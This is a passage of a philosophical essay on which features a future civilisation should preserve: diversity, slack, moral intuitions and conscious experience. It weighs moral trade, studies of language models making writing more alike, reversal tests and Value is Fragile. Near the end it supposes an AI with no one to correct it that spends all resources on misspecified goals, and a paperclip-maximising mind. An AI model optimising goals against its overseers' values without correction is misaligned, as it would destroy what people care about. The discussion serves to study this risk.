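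To avoid that, they need to know what sort of diversity they want. People can differ in their moral views, meaning what they think is right or good, and in their ways of life, meaning how they work, marry, worship and bring up children. Minds can differ in how they perceive, feel and reason, and species in their ancestry and biology. The delegates could lose any of these kinds of diversity and keep the others. For example, villages might each have their own dress and cooking but agree on every moral question, while neighbours on the same street might live in much the same way but disagree about abortion, eating meat and God.

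Diversity might be worth keeping as a hedge, because others may be right where we are wrong. It might also help people discover what is good. Or a varied world might be better in itself than a uniform one.

### Ten value systems, one of them right

Suppose the delegates have narrowed the candidates to ten value systems. Exactly one is right, all ten are equally likely, and resources spent on a wrong one achieve nothing. The delegates can give each system a tenth of all resources, or pick one at random and give it everything. The better choice depends on how much value the right system would produce with a tenth of the resources compared with all of them.

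| Value from the right system's share | A tenth each | Everything on one (average) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 10% | 10% |
| In proportion to the square root of the share | 32% | 10% |
| Nothing below a share of 15%, then in proportion | 0% | 10% |
| Everything possible from a share of 1% | 100% | 10% |

A system whose goal is as many happy lives as possible fits the first row, because the second million lives are as good as the first. Dividing the resources guarantees 10% of the possible value, while betting gives a 10% chance of all of it. Only a dislike of risk could be a reason to prefer one over the other. The square root describes a system in which the first resources do the most good, and the last row describes one that is easy to satisfy.

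The third row might fit a system that cares about a single enormous project, which is worthless if nobody can finish it. Equal shares guarantee failure in this case. The delegates could instead give a sixth of the resources to each of six systems, for a 60% chance of securing about 17% of the value. The average is again 10%, the same as giving everything to one system.

Equal shares are also less attractive if some systems are more plausible than others. Suppose one has a 30% chance of being right and the other nine split the remaining 70% equally. If value is proportional to resources, the favourite should get everything. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the best division gives the favourite about 62% and each of the others about 4%, which secures 38% of the possible value on average. Equal shares would secure 32%, and giving everything to the favourite would secure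 30%.

All of this assumes the right system is among the ten. If the same few people or the same AI model wrote all ten, the right one may be missing, in which case dividing resources among them protects nothing.

### Trading with people who want something else

A group with a tenth of the resources may get much more than a tenth of what it wants by trading with others. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade when people do it to make the world better by their own standards. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved.

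Groups settling space could gain enormously by dividing it according to what each wants. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way, and another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. Each would get about half of what it wants if they split every galaxy in half, but both would get nearly all of it if the first group took the Milky Way and the second took everything else. If nine of the ten value systems were as easy to satisfy as the first group's, diversity would secure nearly all the possible value, whichever system was right.

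Two groups can also share resources by making something they both value. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise. When the groups have equal resources, this is worthwhile only if each gets more than half of what it would get if all the resources went to its own aim.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups will often manage this if they all want as many resources as possible for very particular purposes. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The outcome then depends on how many resources the followers of the right view have before trading. As a rough guess, if one person in a thousand is altruistic when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of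 the people whose wants keep growing with their resources. They might therefore secure only about 1% of the value.

Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays her. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent elsewhere does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh all the good done with the other 99%. Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth large sacrifices, but doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

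Voting can block good trades too. A majority may ban something it cares little about, such as a strange kind of digital mind, even if a minority cares about nothing else. So delegates who rely on trade should give small groups both a vote and a protected right to use their own resources.

### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended experiments in living. He argued that nobody can be certain that an opinion they want to suppress is false, and that people learn what a way of life is worth when somebody lives it. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) extends the idea to whole societies. A morally exploratory world would have many cultures and political systems, free speech, and fairly easy movement between societies, and better ways of life would gradually attract more followers. Such a world would need a few permanent rules, for example against conquest,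 so even people who most want to avoid lock-in would have to accept some of it.

Suppose each new way of raising children has a 5% chance of teaching people something important. If ten communities each try a different way, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten try the same way, the chance is only 5%.

Somebody also has to recognise which community has succeeded. Migration is an imperfect measure of success, because people move to places they expect to enjoy, and a city with addictive entertainment could draw away the residents of a wiser one. Everyone may also copy the successful community, which would eliminate the diversity that made the discovery possible. Delegates who also want diversity as a hedge would have to keep some communities that decline to follow.

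### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, seemed to show that variety is useful even when it means accepting less able people. In their simulation, 2,000 points on a circle each have a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver looks for a high value by checking points at its own three fixed distances ahead, none more than 12 places away, and moves whenever it finds a better one. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when nobody can find an improvement. Groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, and groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.5. The best solvers used similar distances, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

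Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of solvers will beat an equally large group of the best solvers from a still larger pool. They assumed that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that some solver can improve on any answer but the best, and that one solver is better than all the others.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson disputes almost all of this. She argues that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further assumption that no two answers are equally good, and that it is trivial once corrected. Suppose there are six solvers, and each roll of a die adds a copy of one of them to a group. After 50 rolls, the group will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best answer. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 are kept, those will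 almost certainly be 50 copies of the best solver, and the assumptions guarantee that the copies do no better than one of them alone. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. They did worse than the median random group, so randomness may have helped more than diversity did.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a replication of the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when.

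That seems the fairest verdict. The simulation hardly tests ability, since in one typical run the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. It also has little to do with moral disagreement, because every solver agrees about which answers are better. But one of Thompson's objections is weaker for AI systems than for people. The objection is that ten people painting a house will not all paint the same wall, whereas ten copies of an algorithm would. Ten copies of an AI adviser may well make the same mistake, so the delegates would gain little by asking all ten.

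### Do language models make people more alike?

If everyone consults the same few AI systems, diversity may shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people who worked without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity figure comes from only six observations.

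The way people use AI may explain much of this loss. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who could see one AI-generated plot idea wrote stories that were 10.7% more similar to one another than those of writers without AI. All the ideas came from the same prompt. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) instead had a model write plots as ten invented characters, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Writers who saw these plots produced stories as varied as those of people working alone.

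Models also repeat themselves and one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. Among the 25 models they describe in most detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

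In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. However, nobody had compared the models with people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least diverse of twelve topics, and that better prompts produced more varied answers. In *IDEAFix* (2026), however, prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas still stayed within a shared range.

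Language models may be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For a wider range of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

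These measurements can mislead because the software that compares texts may respond to their length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined six million comments from two political forums on Reddit. An earlier analysis had suggested that conservatives' comments, unlike liberals', became markedly more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, and 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. The difference disappeared once they controlled for length. Patel and colleagues did not control for length, so part of their trend may have the same cause. Experiments in which everyone writes about the same amount are less vulnerable to this problem.

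For moral views, the most relevant evidence concerns what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Heavy use led to nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. The researchers also had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction, but the models made larger changes and all pushed the essays the same way. However, someone who lets a model write an essay may still believe what they believed before.

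It is fairly clear that people who use the same AI in the same way produce more similar work. It is much less clear whether whole societies or people's moral beliefs are becoming more alike. Giving one model ten personalities may be enough to keep stories varied, but it would protect moral disagreement poorly, because all ten could share whatever moral errors the model had learned. The delegates should therefore also want AI systems with different training and owners.

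### Is variety good in itself?

Two hypothetical worlds each have a million people whose lives are equally good. In one, everybody lives the same life, down to the same jokes on the same evenings. In the other, no two lives are alike. Many people would prefer the varied world, but they may be imagining how dull the uniform one would be to watch, even though nobody who lives there is bored.

Variety is not always good. A world with a hundred kinds of torture is no better than a world with one kind that hurts as much. Variety might still make good things better, and people who believe in several separate kinds of value can explain why it seems to. If knowledge, friendship and beauty cannot replace one another, a single way of life will probably leave something out. Westeren defends a pluralism like this, partly because it explains what is lost when climate change erodes Sami reindeer herding,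 even if later generations come to value completely different lives. On this view, the separate goods are what matter, and diversity helps a world contain them all.

### What to save first

Whatever their reasons, the delegates cannot save every species and every way of life. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a rule for such choices in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998). Noah has limited room, so he should give each species a score and take the highest scores first:

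score = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is a species' distinctiveness, or how much diversity would disappear with it. U is its direct worth, such as the pleasure people take in it. ΔP is how much a place on the ark would raise its chance of survival, and C is what the place costs. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Noah has a budget of 6 and is choosing between a popular monkey with many close relatives and the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile whose close relatives all died out long ago.

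| | D | U | ΔP | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Tuatara | 12 | 1 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.65 |

Noah should take the tuatara, although it costs more and people like it less. The monkey would probably survive anyway, and its relatives carry most of its genes. But the value of saving one thing depends on what else survives. If the monkey's relatives died out, its distinctiveness might rise to 20 and its score to 0.75, and Noah should then take the monkey first.

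The delegates could use the same reasoning for ways of life. Ten similar farming villages add less diversity than one farming village and one nomadic community. A second copy of an AI system adds almost none, though if the copy can feel, it may have a strong claim to protection for its own sake. But while biologists can compare genes, there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two moral views are, so delegates will be tempted to call a view distinctive because they like it.

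### Cruel ways of life

A wrong value system may use its share of the resources to cause harm, not just waste it. Suppose one of the ten permits slavery, and the delegates think there is a 1% chance that it is right. If it is right, its share will do 10 units of good, and if it is wrong, 30 units of harm. The expected value of allowing it is then 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 30 = −29.6, even before counting what others could have done with the resources.

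Majorities often call a custom cruel when they only find it strange. Mill strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy, but he opposed stopping it by force, provided that the people involved accepted it and anyone dissatisfied could leave. After intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890. Forethought notes that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Outside pressure can therefore change what people believe as well as what they do, and the same pressure could have ended a harmless custom.

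A right to leave is a good test for adults who know they have it and have somewhere to go, but it doesn't protect a small child, a hen, or a digital mind designed never to complain. The delegates therefore also need a universal minimum standard that forbids torturing or enslaving any being that may be able to suffer. This standard reduces diversity but would hinder discovery little, since historians can study slavery without anyone still being enslaved. A ban is also safer than leaving the matter to trade. Abolitionists could pay slaveholders to free their slaves, but a standing offer would reward anyone who threatened to enslave someone new.

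### Consistent people who disagree

A group can keep many moral views even if each member's views are consistent. Suppose the delegates with circular preferences among plans A, B and C split into three groups, and each group reverses a different one of the three judgements. Each group then has a consistent ranking with a different plan first, and each original judgement still has the support of two of the three groups.

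If the groups vote, however, the majority preferences again form a circle, because two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. A contractor who charged for each change of plan could exploit it for as long as the groups kept voting. If there are three planets, each group can follow its own plan. Groups that must share one planet could draw lots and agree not to reopen the question, or two of them could give way in return for something they want elsewhere.

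## Can thought experiments and moral theories show which features matter?

The delegates have now heard a case for keeping each of the six features, but they cannot keep all six in full. Much of what they heard relied on people's reactions to an imagined world, and a delegate who dislikes the result can usually imagine a different world. They need procedures that anyone can repeat on any feature, including features the list leaves out, such as beauty and wild nature.

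### Taking one feature away

Moore's two lifeless worlds were an application of what he called the method of isolation. To find out whether something is good in itself, he said, people should imagine it existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. Most of the six features could not exist alone, since there is no slack without somebody who has it. The delegates can subtract instead:

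1. Imagine a world that has the feature, then remove the feature and let its effects disappear with it.
2. Note what has become worse.
3. Bring the effects back by some other means, so that the two worlds differ only in the feature itself.
4. Ask whether anything is still missing.

If something is, the feature is a constituent of value. If step 3 made good the whole loss, the feature was only an enabler.

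Settlers with slack, meaning resources beyond what they need to survive, can go on feeding horses that are too old to work. Without slack, competition drives the custom out. But if old horses produced manure worth exactly as much as their hay, and music and philosophy made people just productive enough to replace the resources those activities use, the settlers would live as they did before, even with competition as fierce as ever and every resource going into survival. Perhaps they would lose only the ability to live differently if they wanted to. Delegates who value having real alternatives will count that as a loss, but the settlers would still have most of what made slack valuable.

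Moral intuitions are harder to subtract on their own. Suppose people have a device that turns red whenever somebody does wrong, and that it is more reliable than any human conscience. They obey it, so nobody behaves worse than before, but they feel nothing when they see a man beating a child. Most of us would find this chilling, but these people have lost both their own judgement that the beating is wrong and their distress at seeing it. If they still felt the distress, and needed the device only to tell them that the man is doing wrong, much less would seem to be missing. Compassion therefore looks like a constituent, while the judgement seems useful mainly for detecting wrongdoing.

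The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws a similar distinction for desires. Someone who wants to be free from pain typically wants this for its own sake, rather than as a means to, or evidence of, something else. Delegates can keep asking themselves why they want to preserve a feature until they have no further reason to give.

Subtracting a feature from only one case can mislead. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. On a view often associated with Kant, happiness makes things better when a good person has it and worse when a villain does. Someone who removed happiness only from villains would conclude that happiness is bad. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has pointed out that many arguments in ethics compare two cases that differ in one respect, then assume that this difference matters equally in every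 other case. So the delegates should repeat each subtraction in several different cases.

Some features cannot be subtracted on their own. If friendship involves feeling something for a friend, removing conscious experience also removes friendship. Delegates who miss something in the resulting world cannot tell whether they miss conscious experience or friendship.

### Changing it in the other direction

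People may also want to keep a feature because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered them six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. Of the customers with less reliable service, 58.3% chose what they had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable, more expensive combination.

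Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts can be best in this way, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were, and people who believe it is need to explain why. The US President's Council on Bioethics, for example, worried about the effects of longer lives and said it would not want shorter ones, but it never explained why the present length should be about right.

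Suppose the delegates want to protect the world's 7,000 or so languages. They think losing ten would be bad, but they would not pay anyone to invent ten more. They can explain that a new language would have no poems and no grandparents who speak it. That is a good answer, but it shows they care about particular languages and what people have done with them, so they should stop describing their aim as keeping the number up.

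Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is more demanding. A chemical gets into the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the loss, and surely people should take it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody adds more of it to the water. Nobody would think that a good idea. Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would probably have been good even if the chemical had never been in the water.

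The delegates can apply the same thought experiment to how much people mind the suffering of strangers. If they would offset a chemical that dulled this reaction, and would not put the chemical back once it had gone, they have a reason to want the reaction to be stronger than it is today. They also have a reason not to preserve moral intuitions at their present strength, but no reason to give up the capacity to form them.

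Someone can fail the simple test and still be right, for several reasons. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body, though Bostrom and Ord warn that evolution also gave people a sweet tooth that now harms them, and that it did not optimize for happiness. A change may be more trouble than it is worth, as making everyone four inches taller would be, since doorways and cars suit people of the present height. The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Someone may also think there is no moral reason to create better-off people, only to benefit those who exist anyway. Bostrom and Ord think the double reversal test already accounts for all these replies.

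The tests are less informative about large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best amount. They also apply only to things that come in degrees, so they can't be used to judge the extinction of tigers.

Irreversibility is a further problem for the reversal test. People can abandon an invented language next year, but they can't bring back one that died with its last speaker. The delegates may therefore refuse to lose any languages because they want to keep a choice open, even if they don't believe the present number is best. And if Nebel is right that people can have good reason to preserve a valuable thing that something equally good could replace, attachment to what already exists is not always a bias. So even where the reversal test shows that the delegates need a reason, they may have one.

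### Asking each moral theory

Delegates who distrust their reactions to single cases can turn to whole theories. Hedonism, preference satisfaction and objective-list views are accounts of what makes a life go well. Respect for persons, an idea from Kant, concerns how to treat people. On this view, anyone who can choose for themselves matters as an end, so nobody may use them merely as a tool or replace them with someone happier.

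Each column of the table is based on the assumption that one theory is true and that whoever is in charge already knows it. A feature therefore gets no credit for helping people find the right theory. Under preference satisfaction, a feature also gets no credit just because people happen to want it, since they could want anything.

| Feature | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list | Respect for persons |
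|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | Constituent | Neither | Constituent | Enabler |
| Sentient life | Enabler | Enabler | Enabler | Constituent |
| Moral intuitions | Enabler | Enabler | Enabler | Constituent |
| Consistency | Enabler | Enabler | Enabler | Enabler |
| Slack | Enabler | Enabler | Enabler | Enabler |
| Diversity | Neither | Enabler | Enabler | Neither |

Some of these entries are debatable. Respect for persons protects today's people for their own sake, but it offers little guidance on beetles. A strict Kantian might attribute moral judgement to reason and classify intuitions as an enabler. Hedonists have no use for diversity once they know which minds are happiest, whereas satisfying everyone's preferences requires different things for people with different tastes.

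Suppose the delegates give hedonism a 30% chance of being right, preference satisfaction 20%, objective lists 35% and respect for persons 15%. Under each theory, they score a feature 1 if it is a constituent and 0.5 if it is an enabler. Conscious experience is a constituent under hedonism and objective lists and an enabler under respect for persons, so it scores 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.73. But 0.5 is a guess, and 0.8 might be more appropriate for an enabler that nothing else could replace.

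| Feature | Score if an enabler counts 0.5 | Score if an enabler counts 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Sentient life | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Moral intuitions | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Slack | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Diversity | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Conscious experience falls from first place to fifth, even though no one's view of any moral theory has changed. The ranking depends on how easily each enabler could be replaced, which is a factual question whose answer may differ between features. Diversity comes last either way, but the table understates the case for it, because much of that case rests on uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and each column assumes that a particular theory is.

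The delegates can't easily improve their credences by seeing which theory gives the best advice, because the theories of welfare mostly give the same advice. Health, money and education help people on almost any view. The theories do sometimes conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* mentions a monk who prefers to fast for two weeks for a higher calling, though this won't make him happiest. Its author estimates that such conflicts affect only about a tenth of their own selfish preferences. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and then diverge. For example, a civilisation that can design minds could create vast numbers of beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends. A hedonist might consider that nearly the best possible future,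 while an objective-list theorist would think it wasted almost all the value the future could have had.

### How much is at stake on each theory?

A ranking like this also assumes that the theories measure value in the same units. Suppose the ten contented beings whom the delegates could replace with ten happier ones are all persons. Replacement gains 30 units of happiness if hedonism is right, and wrongs ten people if respect for persons is right. The delegates give hedonism a 40% chance of being right and respect for persons 60%. If each wrong counts as much as losing 1 unit of happiness, replacement is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6. If each wrong counts as 3, it is worth −6. The result depends on the exchange rate between wrongs and happiness, which neither theory contains.

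One suggestion is to give every theory the same scale, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a theory's influence would then depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that counts every happy life equally, this made the best feasible future correspondingly better. Because that future would still be set at 1, the same happy life on Earth would count for less than a billionth of what it had before, which is absurd.

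Another method equalises how much each theory's values vary across possible futures. A third sets the exchange rate using choices on which two theories agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill tried all three approaches on three versions of utilitarianism, which differ over whether there is a limit to how good or bad a future can be. They compared a cautious policy with an ambitious one. The cautious policy gives a 90% chance of what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and at peace on a restored Earth and perhaps beyond it. It also gives a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious policy gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

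Fixing extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 strongly favours caution, while equalising the variation favours it only slightly. Matching the theories pair by pair favours ambition by a wide margin. So delegates who agree on every credence could still choose opposite policies if they compare stakes differently. The theory table helps explain why people disagree about a feature, but its scores depend too much on how stakes are compared to be a basis for deciding what to destroy.

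### Adding and multiplying

The scores in the table treat each feature separately, as if losing one left the value of the others unchanged. A world with five of the six features at full strength and one at zero has five sixths of the possible value if value is an average of the six, but none if value is their product. The third row of the next table comes from Forethought.

| Strength of the six features | Average | Product |
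|---|---|---|
| Five at 1, one at 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.016 |

To find out which description fits, the delegates can set each feature to zero in turn, leave the others at full strength, and judge how much is left. If value requires experience, a world without it has lost everything. A world of identical happy lives has lost something, but most people would say that a great deal remains. These judgements fit neither the average nor the product. They fit a mixture such as

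value = E × (0.8 + 0.2D)

where E is the strength of conscious experience and D is diversity. Without experience nothing is left, and without diversity 80% is. Enablers such as slack don't belong in the formula at all, because counting slack as well as the kindness it protects would count the same good twice.

Schwarz defends the unpopular view that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features. Someone who holds this view could still count "friendship that somebody feels" as a single feature, which disappears when the feeling does. With enough features of this kind, a sum can give any particular world the same value as a product would. The judgement about how much value is left therefore matters more than whether it is calculated by adding or multiplying.

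### A single blow

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. Its examples are minds with nearly all human values but one. A mind without boredom replays one excellent experience forever. Another cares about feelings but not about what they refer to, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. The essay says "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that not every blow would do this.

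The missing value would not return on its own either. Yudkowsky thinks human boredom is a peculiar product of evolution, and that most powerful minds would explore only until they found a good enough option, then repeat it without getting bored.

Because resources are limited, a small omission from a mind's goals can lead to a total loss of value in the world. Suppose an AI has six units of resources, and one unit brings each feature to full strength. If its goals include all six features, each gets a unit. If its designers forgot variety, it has no reason to spend anything on variety and will put the sixth unit toward its other goals. On the product model, this omission reduces the value of its world from 1 to 0.

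The examples are less neutral between moral theories than they look. A hedonist will say that if the repeated experience is the best there could be, repeating it forever is the best future. Hedonism also implies that the mind with false feelings of discovery is no worse off for their being false, and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences might approve of the joyless discoverer. Losing any one of these features removes all of a future's value on some theories and none on others, so someone unsure which theory is right should expect each loss to remove much of the value, but not all of it.

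Each example also removes a value completely. An AI slightly less averse to repetition than people are would presumably still produce some variety, and a factor of 0.9 reduces the total by a tenth. *Value is Fragile* is persuasive about leaving out a value, but much less so about getting its weight slightly wrong. The AI in the example also has no rivals and nobody to correct it. If other people still cared about variety and had some power, they could object before all the resources were used.

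### Is a wonderful future nearly the best one?

*No Easy Eutopia* reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anyone's goals have gone wrong. Most people would rather have common-sense utopia for certain than a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but think it is mistaken. A future could be wonderful by present standards, with everyone content, and still miss most of the value it could have had.

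Their simplest model values a future by multiplying several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. They compare this to a person who has good health, good friends and a comfortable income but also severe depression, which alone can make that person's life closer to an ordinary one than to the best.

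The model's results depend heavily on how many factors people include and whether they treat them as independent. With six independent factors, the average is 1/64, or about 1.6%. If they always rose and fell together, because a wise society gets most things right and a foolish one most things wrong, the average would be 1/7, or about 14%. Splitting diversity into moral views, ways of life, minds and species would make nine independent factors and reduce the average to 0.2%, without any change in the world. So the model illustrates how a good future could fall far short, but it can't show that ours probably will.

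Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument does not rely on multiplying. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society throughout the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. One can avoid this conclusion by assuming a limit to how much good humanity can add. Suppose the limit is low enough that a common-sense utopia around one star achieves more than half of the maximum good, and that bad things have a similar limit. Then if people settle 10²² stars and fill just one with misery, the misery cancels more than half of the maximum good.

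The way to avoid this problem is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, but that also has a strange result. If happy galaxies elsewhere exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the total value from that of extinction to more than half of the best possible. A reader commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy star would hardly matter. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, but replied that on such a view, humanity's early extinction would probably be very good, because a small chance of a terrible future would outweigh the rest.

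Another commenter objected that if value depended on many independent factors, improving one would achieve little. For example, it might raise a future from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth. The most valuable thing to protect would then be a society already likely to get everything right. MacAskill answered that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five, and that people can also look for changes that improve all the factors at once.

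Common-sense utopia has all six features in abundance. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, it could still be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future, so the delegates cannot secure a near-best outcome just by preserving the six. This argument is strong against anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, but weaker against people who take their preference for a guaranteed utopia as evidence that it doesn't.

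### Testing intuitions with intuitions

The delegates have relied throughout on intuitions and consistency, which are themselves among the features they are testing. They used intuitions to judge whether anything was missing from the world with useful manure, and how plausible hedonism is. They used consistency in the reversal test, which requires people to reconcile two of their own judgements. Bostrom and Ord accept that some reliance on intuitive judgement is unavoidable. *Value is Fragile* similarly says that moral progress needs some standard of improvement, and that ours exists only in human brains.

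These checks can help people find out what they care about and where they contradict themselves, but they cannot show that people care about the right things. A mind that wanted only paperclips could carry out every one of them. If it imagined removing the paperclips and producing their effects by other means, it would still find the loss terrible. It would pass the reversal test because it would always want more paperclips, and it would give paperclip theories a credence of 100%.

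The reasoning is less circular than this suggests. Someone can use logic to ask whether consistent values are worth having without assuming that they are. Using an intuition as evidence assumes that it indicates value, but not that having intuitions is part of a good world. So the delegates can fairly use these methods to ask whether consistency or moral intuition is a constituent of a good world. They argue in a circle only when they use intuitions to show that intuitions are reliable.

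Agreement between methods, like agreement between people, is weaker evidence when they share the same mistakes. Suppose each of the four checks wrongly approves a worthless feature 30% of the time, and 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a mistaken intuition that misleads all four at once. All four will then approve a worthless feature at least 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent.

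The delegates' checks probably share some of their mistakes. Many philosophers accept objective-list theories partly because they would refuse to enter the experience machine, so when the theory table and a subtraction agree about the value of real friendship, both may reflect that same reaction. The reversal test is more independent because it relies partly on the fact that few amounts can be best. It can expose a preference for the familiar that the other checks would miss. None of the four checks would expose an error that every delegate shares and that stays the same whichever direction they look. For example, Aristotle could have imagined Athens without slavery, regretted losing the leisure it gave citizens, and found no other way to provide that leisure.

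## What can history and experiments show?

People can later recognise an error that everyone once shared, as they did with the Athenians' error about slavery. The delegates can study how this happens by picking a date, asking what sensible people of the time would have wanted to keep, choosing a mistake that people have since recognised, and looking for the features that helped to correct it.

A committee of well-meaning Britons choosing what to preserve for the future in London in 1750 would probably have kept the monarchy, the established church, Parliament, the navy and the security of property, including property in people. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), most Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade at all considered it an unalterable fact. Probably no one on the committee would have asked to preserve Quaker meetings, yet the campaign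 against slavery, which a small group began in London in the late 1780s, grew largely out of them. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

### Was abolition an accident?

Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that slave labour was still enormously valuable to Britain during the campaign to end slavery. Ending it was also expensive. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* reports that the government paid slave owners £20 million, 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. This evidence counts against the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable. If Williams were right, the delegates could stop worrying about moral features and wait for the economics to change.

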